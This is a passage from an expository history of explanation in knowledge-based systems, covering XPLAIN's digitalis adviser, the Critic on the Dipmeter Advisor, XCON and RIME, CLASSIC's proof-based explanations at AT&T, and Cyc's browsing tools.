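The old program explained its work by translating its code into English, much as MYCIN did with its rules. This kept the explanations up to date, but doctors also had to read about the program's bookkeeping. When it explained how it had checked a patient's thyroid, it described moving the patient's condition from one internal list to another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. It did not state plainly that it would lower the dose.

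XPLAIN, the program Swartout wrote as a replacement, started from two bodies of knowledge. One, the domain model, held facts about cause and effect, such as that a high level of calcium or a low level of potassium in the blood increases the heart's "automaticity". Automaticity is the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker, and it can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Too much digitalis also increases it. These are facts a medical student learns in lectures, and they don't specify what anyone should do.

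The domain principles covered that part. Each had a goal, a pattern to look for in the domain model, and a method. The principle for anticipating poisoning by a drug went roughly like this:

> Look for any finding that can cause the same dangerous change as too much of the drug. If the patient has that finding, reduce the dose. Otherwise, keep it the same.

A third component, the program writer, combined the two:

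1. It began with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning.
2. It found the principle whose goal matched, and compared the principle's pattern with the domain model. Two findings fitted, high calcium and low potassium.
3. It made a copy of the method for each, so that one piece of program lowered the dose for high calcium and another for low potassium.
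4. It worked out what should happen to a patient who had both.
5. It broke down the remaining goals in the same way until it reached basic operations such as multiplication.

The fourth step needed medical knowledge as well as programming. Before putting the two checks in sequence, so that each lowered the dose, the writer had to confirm from the domain model that neither finding caused the other. Otherwise, the dose would be reduced twice for a single problem. The writer also had to confirm that having both findings was worse than having one. Finally, it required each reduction to be a multiplication, since repeated subtraction might take the dose below zero. In one published case, high calcium reduced a dose of 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.

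The writer saved the whole derivation as a tree of goals, along with the facts that matched each principle. It did this once, before any doctor used the adviser.

### One question before and after

Both versions asked the doctor for the patient's calcium level. If the doctor typed "why?", the old Advisor gave an answer that comes to this:

> The main goal is to start treatment. Part of that is checking for sensitivities, and this question is for checking sensitivity due to calcium.

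This is MYCIN's WHY again, a walk up the goals. It doesn't explain what calcium has to do with digitalis. XPLAIN asked about potassium first, and its answer to "why?" there amounted to the following:

> The system is anticipating digitalis poisoning. Low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation. More digitalis also increases automaticity. So if potassium is low, the system reduces the dose.

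When the same doctor then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter reply because it had already explained automaticity. It added only that high calcium has this effect too and that the program would lower the dose, as with potassium.

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, shows where each sentence of the potassium answer came from. The first sentence comes from the goal one level up in the saved tree. The next two come from the principle's pattern, filled in with matching facts from the domain model, and the last comes from the principle's method, filled in the same way. The English generator was simple, and most of the improvement came from what the writer had saved.

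Developers could also label the steps in a principle's method as computing details, and XPLAIN then left those steps out of its explanations to doctors. One label on a principle applied to every part of the program derived from it.

The rebuilding also exposed an error. The old Advisor had treated myxedema, a disease of the thyroid, as a sensitivity like high calcium, which is why it had a factor of 0.67. When Swartout tried to fit myxedema into the domain model, it failed the test that its effects should add to those of the other sensitivities. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up, but doesn't make the heart more sensitive. It therefore belonged in the calculation of how fast the body gets rid of the drug. Swartout diagnosed the error himself, but he looked into it because XPLAIN required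 him to supply a reason. No trace of the old program would have pointed to the error, because the program was doing exactly what its author intended.

XPLAIN's explanations left out the tests in step 4, although whether two conditions add to each other is a medical question. The developer had to supply numerical weights, and the published answers don't explain why high calcium should cut the dose by a fifth rather than a third. Swartout had rebuilt major portions of the Advisor, but not yet the parts that judged whether the patient was getting better, adjusted the dose in response and modelled the drug's excretion. He didn't report a trial in which doctors compared the two sets of explanations.

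### From explaining a program to maintaining it

XPLAIN was designed so that people would change the knowledge and have the automatic writer regenerate the program. The old Advisor had also checked for a shortage of oxygen in the blood. Swartout writes that restoring this check would only require adding the right causal links to the domain model. The writer would then generate the question, the dose reduction and the material for explaining both. An engineer working on another drug could keep the principle about anticipating poisoning and replace the facts.

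The Explainable Expert Systems project, which Swartout and his colleagues started at the University of Southern California in the mid-1980s, treated maintenance as equal in importance to explanation. It kept several kinds of knowledge separate: definitions of terms, facts about the field, methods for solving problems, and the history of what the program did in a particular case. Separate definitions addressed a weakness in XPLAIN. The old Advisor had a procedure called "check sensitivities" but never defined a sensitivity. XPLAIN's principle implicitly defined one as a finding that causes a dangerous change which digitalis also causes. But Swartout admitted that the program was not explicit about which term it was defining, and he expected this to cause trouble in more complex fields. When a term has its own definition, an engineer can correct it in one place, and the automatic program writer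 carries the correction into every part of the program that uses the term.

He also suggested saving old versions, though in 1983 this was only a proposal. An earlier Digitalis Advisor had cut the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, while a later one based the reduction on how low the potassium was. A doctor who returned after a long absence might wonder why the reduction for a slightly low level had become so small. A program that had recorded the change and the reason for it could tell the doctor why.

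All this requires someone to state the facts and principles explicitly. Swartout first planned to write the design records by hand because he feared that automatic programming would be too hard. He later conjectured that once he had represented the knowledge well enough to explain the program, generating the program automatically was not much more work. His experience was with part of one adviser, in a field where the causes are fairly well understood.

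Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, describe a method that takes less work. In their experimental system, an author who didn't want to break a rule into smaller causal steps could attach a short text about the mechanism behind it, which takes a minute or two per rule. But an engineer can change the rule and forget to update the text, and the program can't detect the mismatch. Swartout had found the same weakness in ready-made explanations.

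### Using recorded reasons to find the fault

A program can use recorded reasons too. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (Smith, Mitchell and colleagues, 1985) describes a component called the Critic, which used the reasons behind rules, or "justifications", to try to work out what had gone wrong after a user corrected a conclusion. TEIRESIAS had relied on its expert to say why a rule had failed.

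They tested the idea on the Dipmeter Advisor, a program from the oil-services company Schlumberger that inferred the shape of underground rock from borehole measurements. One of its rules, NFR12, identifies a "late fault", a break that occurred after the surrounding rock had become compact. The rule concludes that a normal fault is late if the measurements above it show a certain pattern less than 50 feet long.

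The 50 feet looks arbitrary without the reasons behind it. Compacted rock bends little, so a late fault has only a thin zone of distorted rock beside it, less than 13 feet thick in the Gulf Coast. Faults there tilt by less than 75 degrees. The length of borehole inside the zone equals the zone's thickness divided by the cosine of the tilt, so it is at most 13/cos 75°, or just over 50 feet.

Suppose a user points out that the program has failed to recognise a late fault. The Critic goes back through the reasons as follows:

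1. From the trace and a few questions to the user, it finds that NFR12 should have applied and that one condition stopped it. The pattern was longer than 50 feet.
2. It looks at the statements supporting that condition and sets aside those that are true by definition.
3. It puts off statements that come straight from geological theory, to reconsider only if nothing else explains the failure.
4. It rules out statements whose failure would have had the opposite effect. NFR12 assumes that the borehole has not caved in, for example, but a cave-in would make the pattern look shorter, and this one was too long.
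5. Two suspects remain: the 13 feet and the 75 degrees. One of them may be too low.

The Critic then looks for other measurements that would settle the question. A tilt of 80 degrees would be enough, since 13/cos 80° is about 75 feet. Even then, changing the rule may be a mistake. Smith and colleagues would raise the limit if the assumption is often wrong, but if the fault is a rare exception, they would leave NFR12 alone and only update the statistics. They call rules like this "convenient falsehoods". A strictly correct version would require the angle of the fault, which the user seldom knows, so it would rarely apply.

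The reasons also record that both figures come from the Gulf Coast. NFR12 omits this restriction because its authors judged that it rarely mattered. An engineer who wanted to use the program in another region would learn only from the reasons which two numbers to check first.

The reasons for this one rule involved some 65 supporting statements, which the researchers had put together by hand. They warned that collecting so many could be a serious burden on the specialists, and reported a prototype that generated rules from an approximate theory of the field and saved the reasons, much as XPLAIN had. The Critic itself was a simple implementation that could do little except start a discussion with the specialist if the underlying theory was wrong.

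### XCON: thousands of changes without recorded reasons

XCON, a program at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, is a difficult case for the view that a large knowledge base needs this kind of explanation. Digital sold computers in a huge number of combinations of processors, memory, cabinets and cables, and orders often left out necessary parts. XCON checked each order, added the missing parts and worked out where everything should go. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the first version, called R1.

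Digital began using XCON in 1980, when it had fewer than 1,000 rules. By 1987 it had about 6,200, and the company was changing roughly half of them every year as its products changed, or about twelve every working day. The rules had no saved derivation like XPLAIN's. McGuinness and Patel-Schneider's "impossible" therefore doesn't hold here either, at least for explanations that include the rationale. Configuration mistakes can be easier to notice than medical ones, though, since a technician assembling a computer can see that a board doesn't fit, whereas a doctor may never learn that a dose was slightly wrong.

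Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen, who studied XCON's maintainability in 1987, considered its performance satisfactory but found that the program was becoming harder to change. One cause was the way its rule language, OPS5, chose between rules when several applied at once. It preferred rules that matched the newest information and, other things being equal, rules with more conditions. A programmer who added a condition to narrow a rule might therefore also move it ahead of another rule. As with the order of conditions in MYCIN, this meant that rules written separately could still affect one another.

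Digital's remedy was RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit", a new rule language and a method for writing rules in it. Developers divided configuration into tasks and gave each rule a specific role within its task. Some rules proposed a next step, others eliminated unsuitable steps or chose among the rest, and others carried out the chosen step or checked whether the task was complete. An engineer adding a new disk drive could then tell which group of rules to read and where to put a new one, without guessing the order in which OPS5 would run them.

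Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, two of whom worked for Digital, expected the RIME version to be easier to maintain. They were writing while Digital was still converting the rules, so this was an informed judgement of the design, not a measurement of how long changes took, or how many went wrong, before and after the conversion.

Digital did offer explanations to salespeople. XSEL, a companion program, helped them choose components and passed the resulting order to XCON. Its explanation facility was meant to let them ask about the parts and the reasons for the system's choices. A salesperson can use such an answer to defend an order to a customer, but an answer about one order does little to show an engineer why a rule is in the knowledge base or what else relies on it, which the engineer needs to know before editing the rule.

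### What each remedy costs

RIME and NEOMYCIN both made explicit when a rule should apply and what job it does in the program. XPLAIN and the Critic dealt with the reasons for a rule that come from the world outside the program. RIME would help an engineer see that a rule exists to eliminate an unsuitable cabinet, but not whether the cabinet is unsuitable because it overheats or because Digital has stopped making it. The engineer could delete the rule along with the product only in the second case. An expert may not be able to supply the missing reason. The physicians Clancey questioned very often couldn't say why a rule they followed was correct.

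Most of the work of restructuring comes at the start. Digital had to rewrite thousands of rules while the old version was still handling orders and still changing. Recording reasons adds work to every edit. If each of the 3,100 rules that changed in a year had as many supporting statements as NFR12, engineers would have to review about 200,000 statements annually. That estimate is crude, since many rules would share the same support and most configuration rules are probably simpler than a geological rule, but reviewing even a tenth as many would be a great deal of work.

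A program writer avoids some of this by producing the reasons along with the rules, but only if the field has a theory good enough to derive the rules from. Otherwise, it is more realistic to record the reasons for only some of the rules. At Ana's university, a note linking the training rule to the security desk's old procedure for passes would have taken a minute to write, and the desk could have checked it whenever the procedure changed. The rule that Lab 3's staff may enter Lab 3 didn't need a note.

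## CLASSIC: explaining product configurations at AT&T

AT&T's equipment division, Network Systems, had much the same problem as Digital. It sold telephone equipment in a huge number of combinations and changed some of its products almost as fast as Digital did. It used PROSE, a family of programs, to turn a customer's requirements into a complete, valid list of parts. PROSE worked mainly from definitions rather than from thousands of separate rules, as XCON did. It ran on CLASSIC, a description-logic system from AT&T Bell Laboratories that stores definitions of classes and infers what follows from them. Many of those conclusions came from the logic rather than from rules written by experts, so CLASSIC's designers needed a different way to explain them.

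### From a few requirements to a parts list

*Living with CLASSIC* (Brachman, McGuinness and colleagues, 1991) describes three kinds of building block. Individuals are particular things, such as one winery's Semillon. Classes, which the paper calls concepts, are kinds of thing, such as white wine. Roles are properties that connect individuals, such as the grape in a wine. An engineer defines a class by naming more general classes and restricting roles, so a Chardonnay wine might be a wine whose grapes include Chardonnay. CLASSIC then places the class in the hierarchy and recognises any individual that meets the definition. Engineers can also attach a rule to a class, and CLASSIC applies the rule to every member it recognises.

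The designers kept the language small, with no general way to express "or" or "not", so that CLASSIC could draw its conclusions quickly. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), who built PROSE, found that this caused no major problems for their products (*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*).

The first of those products was the DACS IV-2000, a system for connecting digital telephone lines. A full installation has nine seven-foot frames, each with up to four shelves or modules of electronics, and can cost a million dollars or more. Wright and colleagues guessed that there were over 100,000 valid combinations. A sales consultant entered a few requirements, mainly how much traffic the system had to carry, and within minutes PROSE produced a price and a parts list, including the cables and software. When staff prepared the specifications by hand,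 getting them to the factory usually took one to two weeks.

Two rules for a single shelf show how one requirement affects another. The shelf has seven slots, which line packs (circuit boards that carry telephone lines) share with monitoring packs. The rules are:

- line packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs
- line packs = (lines ÷ 28) − common packs

Common packs supply power and connections, and a shelf has at most one set. An order for 140 lines with one set needs 140/28 − 1 = 4 line packs, which leaves three slots for monitoring. An order for 224 lines, the most the shelf can carry, needs seven line packs and leaves no slots for monitoring. If the customer also asks for two monitoring packs, the first rule allows only five line packs, so the order is impossible. PROSE reported such conflicts and left the user to decide which requirement to drop.

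McGuinness and Patel-Schneider (1998), in *Usability Issues in Knowledge Representation Systems*, report that in the largest products an object could have thousands of parts and one decision could easily have hundreds of consequences. Because such equipment was too technical for teaching, McGuinness, Resnick and Isbell (1995), in *Description Logic in Practice*, present a smaller configurator for home theatres that reasons in a similar way. The customer states a level of quality and a main use, such as music or films, and CLASSIC works out descriptions of between 6 and 20 components. A further requirement for one component may then restrict the others.

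### Proofs instead of a replay

MYCIN could explain its conclusions by replaying its rules because medical experts had written each rule as a step in their own reasoning. CLASSIC's main inference is subsumption, which means that every member of one class must also be a member of another. To test for this quickly, CLASSIC first expands each class's description to include everything it implies, then compares the two descriptions piece by piece.

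The rewritten descriptions can look strange. *Asking Queries about Frames* (Borgida and McGuinness, 1996) gives the example of a person with at most zero pets. This description is equivalent to one in which all the person's pets belong to NOTHING, a class with no members. CLASSIC may add the second description to simplify a later comparison. Such additions are of little use to an engineer who wants to know why one product is a kind of another. McGuinness and Patel-Schneider report that a trace of the procedure is typically very long and "littered with details of the implementation".

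McGuinness and Borgida, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, therefore stopped trying to show what the program had done. Their explanations showed why the conclusion followed, as a proof built from a fixed set of rules. Each rule has its conditions above a line and its conclusion below. The rule for "all" restrictions is:

```
        ⊢ C ⇒ D
-------------------------
⊢ (all p C) ⇒ (all p D)
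```

The symbol ⊢ means "it is provable that", and C ⇒ D means that every C is a D. In words, if every C is a D, then anything whose p's are all C's also belongs to the class of things whose p's are all D's. For example, let C be PERSON, D be MAMMAL and p be the role "child". Every person is a mammal, so anything whose children are all persons also belongs to the class of things whose children are all mammals. Something with no children belongs to both classes, because it has no child that could break either restriction. A newcomer who reads "all children are persons" as implying that there are some children may be surprised that CLASSIC includes things with no children.

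Another rule detects conflicting bounds:

```
⊢ C ⇒ (atleast m r)    ⊢ C ⇒ (atmost n r)    n < m
-----------------------------------------------------
                  ⊢ C ⇒ NOTHING
```

If every C has at least m fillers for the role r and at most n, and n is smaller than m, then nothing can be a C. For example, if r is "speaker" and a home theatre must by definition have at least five speakers, a customer who asks for one with at most two has described a system that nobody can build. The explanation needs only the two bounds, where each came from, and the name of the rule. The order in which CLASSIC found the bounds doesn't matter.

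The proof does not depend on how the reasoner is programmed, so CLASSIC's developers, unlike MYCIN's, could make the reasoner faster without changing the explanations. But a proof of what follows logically is less useful for finding a bug in the reasoner, because it leaves out the steps where the bug would be. It also can't show a conclusion that the reasoner should have drawn but didn't. McGuinness and Patel-Schneider recognised this problem of missed conclusions, and pointed to a method that completes the reasoning about one aspect of an object and then explains what had been missing.

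### Splitting a long explanation

A proof can still be too long to read. *Explaining subsumption in description logics* (Borgida and McGuinness, 1994) addresses this by using "atomic descriptions" and "atomic explanations" to split a compound description into parts that can each be explained separately.

Their later paper on queries defines a picky eater as someone who eats at most two things, all of them sweet foods. Suppose an engineer asks why CLASSIC puts picky eaters under a class defined as "eats at most three things, all of them food". The question splits into two:

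1. Why does a picky eater eat at most three things? Because the definition sets a limit of two, and two is less than three.
2. Why is everything a picky eater eats food? Because it is all sweet food, every sweet food is a food, and the rule for "all" restrictions does the rest.

Neither answer depends on the other. An engineer who doubts only the second can ignore the first and ask why every sweet food is a food. If someone has classed a scented candle as a sweet food, the engineer will find the mistake there. In *Explaining reasoning in description logics*, McGuinness (1996) used this splitting to answer follow-up questions automatically. She also constructed counterexamples to explain why one class did *not* fall under another. Later researchers worked on readable proofs for richer logics, where a single step may be much harder to follow.

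CLASSIC did not keep these explanations ready. McGuinness, Patel-Schneider and Resnick (1999), in *Knowledge base management system with enhanced explanation of derived information*, a patent on the explanation facility, describe how it produced them:

1. When a user asks about an object, CLASSIC sets aside everything it had derived about that object and keeps what people had told it.
2. It derives the rest again, this time recording the source of each piece.
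3. For a short explanation, it shows only the immediate source, such as the class from which an object inherited a restriction.
4. For a complete one, it looks up the source of that source, and continues until it reaches a statement someone entered or a rule that fired.

MYCIN recorded its reasoning as it went along. CLASSIC derived everything a second time when someone asked for an explanation, which made the answer slower but meant the system did not have to store the history of every conclusion.

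Wright and colleagues note that some of PROSE's compatibility rules came from the physical structure of the equipment, while others were there for marketing reasons or to keep manufacturing cheap. A proof that stops at "this rule fired" doesn't show an engineer which kind of rule it was, a problem Clancey would have recognised. The developers could attach an English sentence to a rule, and for the shelf they noted that line packs and monitoring packs share the seven slots. Such a sentence can go out of date, as Wallis and Shortliffe's notes could.

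### The four inferences users needed explained

McGuinness and Patel-Schneider looked at what users needed and at logs of questions to the help desk. They concluded that all of CLASSIC's inferences should be explained, but that four kinds were critical. To illustrate all four, suppose that vegetarians eat only plants, nothing is both a plant and meat, and Mary is a vegetarian who eats a certain stew.

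- **Inheritance.** Mary is a vegetarian, so whatever holds for vegetarians holds for her. She eats only plants.
- **Propagation.** Mary eats only plants, and she eats the stew, so the stew is a plant. A statement about Mary has become a conclusion about something else.
- **Rule firing.** An engineer has attached a rule to the class of vegetarians, for example that every vegetarian gets the meat-free menu. CLASSIC applies it to Mary.
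- **Contradiction.** Someone has also entered that the stew is meat, which a plant cannot be.

The first development version explained only these four, to save money, but the two versions that AT&T and Bell Labs were supporting in 1998 explained everything. One demonstration system also had ready-made English sentences for the most common inferences, for people who knew no logic.

McGuinness and Patel-Schneider write that without automatic explanations of the four kinds of inference, "the system was not usable". Their account is useful evidence because they had watched people use CLASSIC at work for more than eight years. But they were also two of its designers, and they don't report in their paper how many questions were in the logs or how many concerned each kind of inference.

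An earlier account suggests that "not usable" is too strong, at least for PROSE. Wright and colleagues reported in 1993 that every Network Systems sales region was using it, although they only expected that the English sentences attached to rules would "eventually" help it explain what it was doing. PROSE already had error messages written specially for conflicting requirements. McGuinness and Patel-Schneider themselves say elsewhere in their paper that CLASSIC had to be able to recover from contradictions and let people examine them before AT&T could put PROSE into service, but needed the full explanation facility before PROSE could be *widely* used. The case for explaining contradictions is therefore stronger than the case for the other three.

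PROSE was a commercial success. McGuinness and Wright (1998), in *Conceptual modelling for configuration*, report that it had configured over $4 billion worth of equipment for AT&T and Lucent, the company that took over AT&T's equipment business. But the explanation facility wasn't the only reason. McGuinness and Patel-Schneider also list a version of CLASSIC in the programming language C, a large interface to other programs, a tool for entering product knowledge, and a lot of promotion. Nobody compared engineers who had explanations with those who didn't.

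### Explaining a contradiction after CLASSIC has removed it

Contradictions were also the hardest of the four to explain, because of how CLASSIC recovered from them. A system that has stored a contradiction can't be relied on for much else, so when CLASSIC found one, it immediately returned to a consistent state. It used a form of truth maintenance, recording which conclusions depended on which statements so that withdrawing a statement also withdrew the conclusions that depended on it.

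This also helped PROSE's users in their ordinary work. A customer who changed her mind about one feature halfway through a session could cancel it without losing her other choices.

CLASSIC kept a coarse record of dependencies, because a full one would have taken too much time to compute and too much memory to store. Each individual had one list of the individuals to which it had passed information, and another of those that CLASSIC might need to reclassify if it changed. With these lists, CLASSIC could find the affected individuals, remove the old conclusions and reclassify those individuals. The designers accepted that withdrawing a statement would be slower than adding one, because they expected users to ask questions most often and withdraw statements less often.

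Mary's stew shows why the recovery got in the way of explanation. Suppose the knowledge base already contains the statements that she eats the stew and that it is meat, and an engineer now adds that she is a vegetarian:

1. CLASSIC concludes by inheritance that Mary eats only plants.
2. It concludes by propagation that the stew is a plant.
3. The stew is now both plant and meat, so CLASSIC reports an error on the stew, although the engineer had only mentioned Mary.
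4. CLASSIC rejects the new statement and withdraws the conclusions from steps 1 and 2.

The engineer now wants to know what was wrong with the stew. In the restored knowledge base, the stew is meat and Mary eats it, but no statement makes her a vegetarian. The conclusion that the stew was a plant, which is half of the contradiction, is gone. An explanation facility that can read only the current knowledge base therefore cannot explain the contradiction.

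The patent by McGuinness and colleagues describes a solution in which CLASSIC saves the evidence before it restores the knowledge base. It makes a copy, called an error object, of the individual with the contradiction and of every other object that the new statement had changed. The engineer can print these copies or ask for explanations of them, as with any other object. The copy of the stew still includes the conclusion that it is a plant, and a complete explanation traces this through Mary to the statement that she is a vegetarian.

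In a real configuration, the chain from the new statement to the contradiction could be much longer, so the designers added a command that found and explained the latest error without the user having to name an object.

CLASSIC rejected the newest statement because it had triggered the contradiction, but that is weak evidence that this statement was the false one. Mary may well be a vegetarian, and the person who entered the stew as meat may have misread "mushroom" on the menu. An engineer who saw only the rejection might give up on a true statement and leave the false one in place. The error objects let the engineer see all the statements involved and check each against the facts, much as Poole and Mackworth's procedure does for Ana.

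### Choosing what is worth showing

Engineers also had trouble reading the descriptions CLASSIC built, even when there was no error. In the home-theatre demonstration, the description of a typical stereo system could fill four pages. It included prices and model numbers, but also where to draw each component on a picture of the rack and which more general classes the component belonged to. Someone preparing an order might want only the model numbers and prices.

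CLASSIC's designers called their remedy pruning. For each class, an engineer declares what is worth printing or explaining, and every subclass and member inherits the declaration. Borgida and McGuinness's 1996 paper develops a language for such declarations, based on an earlier design already in use in CLASSIC. An engineer writes a pattern with question marks where the values should go. This one finds the price of each component of a stereo:

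```
[fills component ?x as [fills price ?y]]
```

The patterns can depend on context. Most people don't need to see the sugar content of every food, but an engineer can give the class of diabetics a pattern that shows the sugar content of whatever a diabetic eats. A pattern can also leave out the obvious. For example, it could show a restriction on someone's living parents only if the restriction is narrower than "they are persons".

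A pattern can have more than one correct match. If an engineer asks for an upper limit on the number of things a picky eater may eat, 2 is correct, but so is every higher number, because anyone who eats at most two things also eats at most three. Borgida and McGuinness therefore require the most specific answer, which is 2. Engineers can also use the same language for browsing, for example to find the classes immediately above a given class. In the systems that Borgida and McGuinness knew, engineers had to call a special function for each kind of question like this or write a small program.

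According to the patent, users could also narrow a single request by asking about one property of an object, leaving out certain kinds of inference, or choosing where a complete explanation should stop.

McGuinness and Patel-Schneider report that pruning cut the descriptions and explanations to about a tenth of their length in at least one application, and that this application could not have shown users object descriptions without it. They don't name the application or say how they measured the reduction. A tenfold cut would shorten the four pages on the stereo to less than half a page, though they don't connect the two figures.

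A shorter description is easier to read, but it may leave out the cause of an error. The engineer has to decide what is interesting before anything goes wrong, and an unexpected error may well involve a detail that seemed uninteresting. A pattern for salespeople that listed only model numbers and prices would suit most orders of the DACS IV-2000, but it would hide the number of free slots on a shelf, which made the order for 224 lines and two monitoring packs impossible. CLASSIC let users control the pruning settings, so an engineer could turn them off, but would have a reason to do so only after suspecting that something was missing.

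## Cyc: browsing and tracing millions of common-sense statements

CLASSIC's designers kept its language small to keep the reasoner fast, but the Cyc project chose a more expressive language at the expense of speed. Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to give computers common sense, and the company Cycorp later continued the work. Within a few years of its start, the project had replaced its first, simple language with one that could express almost anything people tell each other, including what one person believes another person wants. Cyc became harder to inspect because its knowledge base grew very large and general reasoning over it was very slow.

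Cyc was a response to programs like MYCIN, which failed badly outside their subject. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a skin-disease program whose "patient" is a rusty 1969 Chevrolet. After the user answers questions about whether there are spots on the body and what colour they are, the program diagnoses measles, because nobody had entered the fact that inanimate objects don't get diseases. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) lists other facts that people take for granted: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Such statements seldom appear in print because readers already know them, so Cyc's staff wrote them by hand.

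### From one million statements to tens of millions

Published figures for Cyc's size measure different things. Lenat's figure for 1995 covers general statements that people had written, and excludes millions more that Cyc had derived and stored. *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, by Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, gives a combined total of facts and rules for mid-2004. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the number of hand-written statements, nearly all general, after 2,000 person-years of work.

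| Date | Statements | Terms | Named contexts | Specialised reasoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | – | – | – | 20 |
| 1995 | about 1 million | about 100,000 | hundreds | – |
| Mid-2004 | over 2.2 million | over 250,000 | – | over 700 |
| 2023 | tens of millions | – | about 10,000 | over 1,100 |

The last statement count probably includes a great many simple statements. Witbrock and colleagues report that experts in their trials wrote about three rules an hour. At that speed, 2,000 person-years of 2,000 hours each would yield 12 million rules. An entry such as "surgeons are doctors" takes far less time than a rule, and Cycorp also built tools to speed up the work.

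Lenat called the exact number of statements in Cyc a red herring. In 1995 Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and one general statement, that two professions are usually independent unless one is a kind of the other, saved the staff from writing about a million statements like "surgeons are rarely masons". Browsing shows only stored statements, so an engineer who looks up surgeons will find nothing about masons, although Cyc can readily infer that a given surgeon is probably not a mason. To find out where that conclusion came from, the engineer needs an explanation.

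### Contexts that may contradict each other

At first the staff put every statement into one pool, so they had to word each one to be true nearly everywhere. They later divided the knowledge base into contexts, which Cycorp calls microtheories. Panton and colleagues illustrate the need with a father who tells his child that Dracula is a vampire, which is true in fiction, and a moment later that vampires don't exist, which is true in the real world.

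Statements within a context must be consistent with one another, but two contexts may contradict each other. Panton and colleagues considered it impossible to keep millions of statements consistent as a whole. A context also holds shared assumptions, so nobody has to repeat them in each statement. For example, "Fluorine is a gas" belongs to a context that assumes ordinary temperatures and pressures. Contexts can also inherit from one another. The context for Canadian professional hockey draws on those for hockey, professional sports and the period since 1900.

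This would have given Ana's university another way to repair its knowledge base. An engineer using Cyc could keep the rule about safety training but confine it to a context for the years when it was true, so that it no longer applied to Ana. Someone would still have to notice that the procedure had changed, and anyone reading the rule would also have to read its context to know when it applies.

### Finding one statement among millions

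Reading 20 million statements at five seconds each would take about nine and a half years of eight-hour days, without a day off. Lenat wrote that building Cyc "forced" the project to develop ways of browsing and editing an immense knowledge base. The project also had to help dozens of people stay focused while entering knowledge, and to spare programmers months of learning how Cyc worked inside. Lenat made the remark in a single sentence and did not describe how the staff had managed before. As one of Cyc's builders, he testified that the tools were necessary, but nobody seems to have measured how much they helped.

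Cycorp's *Glossary* describes the main tool, the KB Browser, as a set of tools for expert users. An engineer who wants to know what Cyc holds about termites might go through these steps:

1. The engineer starts from an English word. Cyc has a lexicon that links words and phrases to its terms, and keeps the different meanings of a word apart.
2. The term has an index, which gathers the statements that mention it. One is `(hasDiet Termite Wood)`, which Cyc can also display as "Termites typically eat wood."
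3. From there the engineer can follow links up to broader classes, such as insects, or down to particular kinds of termite. A statement about diet may turn out to sit higher up, where it covers many more animals.
4. The engineer opens a statement to see its context and its support. A yellow ball marks a statement that allows exceptions, and a white ball one that currently has none.

A statement's support shows whether someone entered it or Cyc derived it. For an entered statement, Cyc records which user or program entered it and when. For a derived one, it records the statements used to derive it. Some statements have both kinds of support, so an engineer may delete an entry and find that the statement remains because Cyc can still derive it from others.

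Cyc also lists a statement's dependents, the stored conclusions that rely on it. This can help prevent the hasty repair that would have dropped Ana from the fire list. If Cyc had derived and stored the fire list in advance, her place on it would appear among the dependents of the fact that she works in Lab 3. If Cyc worked out the fire list only when someone asked, it would have no stored conclusion to show, and the engineer would get no warning.

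The record of who entered a statement doesn't include the reason for it. If that person still works at Cycorp, a colleague can ask them, but the project has run for four decades, so many of those people will have left.

Some of the other methods are simpler. An engineer can ask Cyc a question, save it as a test with one click, and rerun it after later changes. Staff also flip back and forth between two almost identical windows to spot the difference, which they call PlutoDiff because an astronomer discovered Pluto this way.

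### Help with writing a new statement

Cycorp's staff identified much of the knowledge to enter into Cyc by looking at ordinary sentences. Lenat and Marcus give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." A reader knows that the wet head belongs to the horse, because horses have heads and barns do not. Before entering a statement such as "horses have heads," the staff tried to make it as general as they could.

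One tool helps with this by moving up the class hierarchy. Suppose an engineer has written that different horses don't share a leg. The tool can replace "horse" with successively broader classes, up to "physical object", and "leg" with broader ones, up to "physical part". The statement becomes "different physical objects don't share physical parts". The engineer has to decide where to stop. Lenat and Marcus point out that going further would be doubtful, since many objects share an owner or a country of origin.

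Even the general statement they stopped at has exceptions. A car and its engine are different physical objects, but they share spark plugs. Cyc can handle this because most of its statements hold only by default, and an engineer can record exceptions to them. But a statement this general applies to far more of the knowledge base than the one about horses, so an overlooked exception can lead to wrong conclusions about cars, houses and conjoined twins.

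Another tool shows the engineer any existing statements that seem to contradict the new one. CLASSIC rejected any statement that caused a contradiction, but Cycorp's staff treated contradictions as useful because they often meant that both statements were true in different contexts, such as different years. The staff then moved each statement to the context where it was true.

Forms for less-trained contributors were stricter and could reject an entry outright. In an example from Witbrock and colleagues, someone enters that Michael Witbrock is lawn furniture. Cyc rejects the entry because he is an animal, lawn furniture is a manufactured product, and nothing can be both. Cyc can also use what it has recorded about its own coverage. It holds nearly every existing country, so an unfamiliar country in a report of a terrorist attack is probably a mistake, while an unfamiliar person probably isn't.

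Like other consistency checks, these miss many false statements. Witbrock and colleagues acknowledge that one large effort to collect data on terrorism brought in many incorrect statements along with tens of thousands of useful ones. In some of Cyc's forms, a green light beside an accepted statement means that Cyc has found no inconsistency, but a contributor could easily take it to mean that the statement is true.

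### How Cyc explains an answer

Lenat and Marcus work through the question of whether a parent who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc needs several general statements to answer it, among them that a daughter is a child of her parents, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy to learn of such an accomplishment by someone they love, and that happy people smile. To test the answer, the reasoner assumes that the parent is not smiling and combines statements until it reaches a contradiction.

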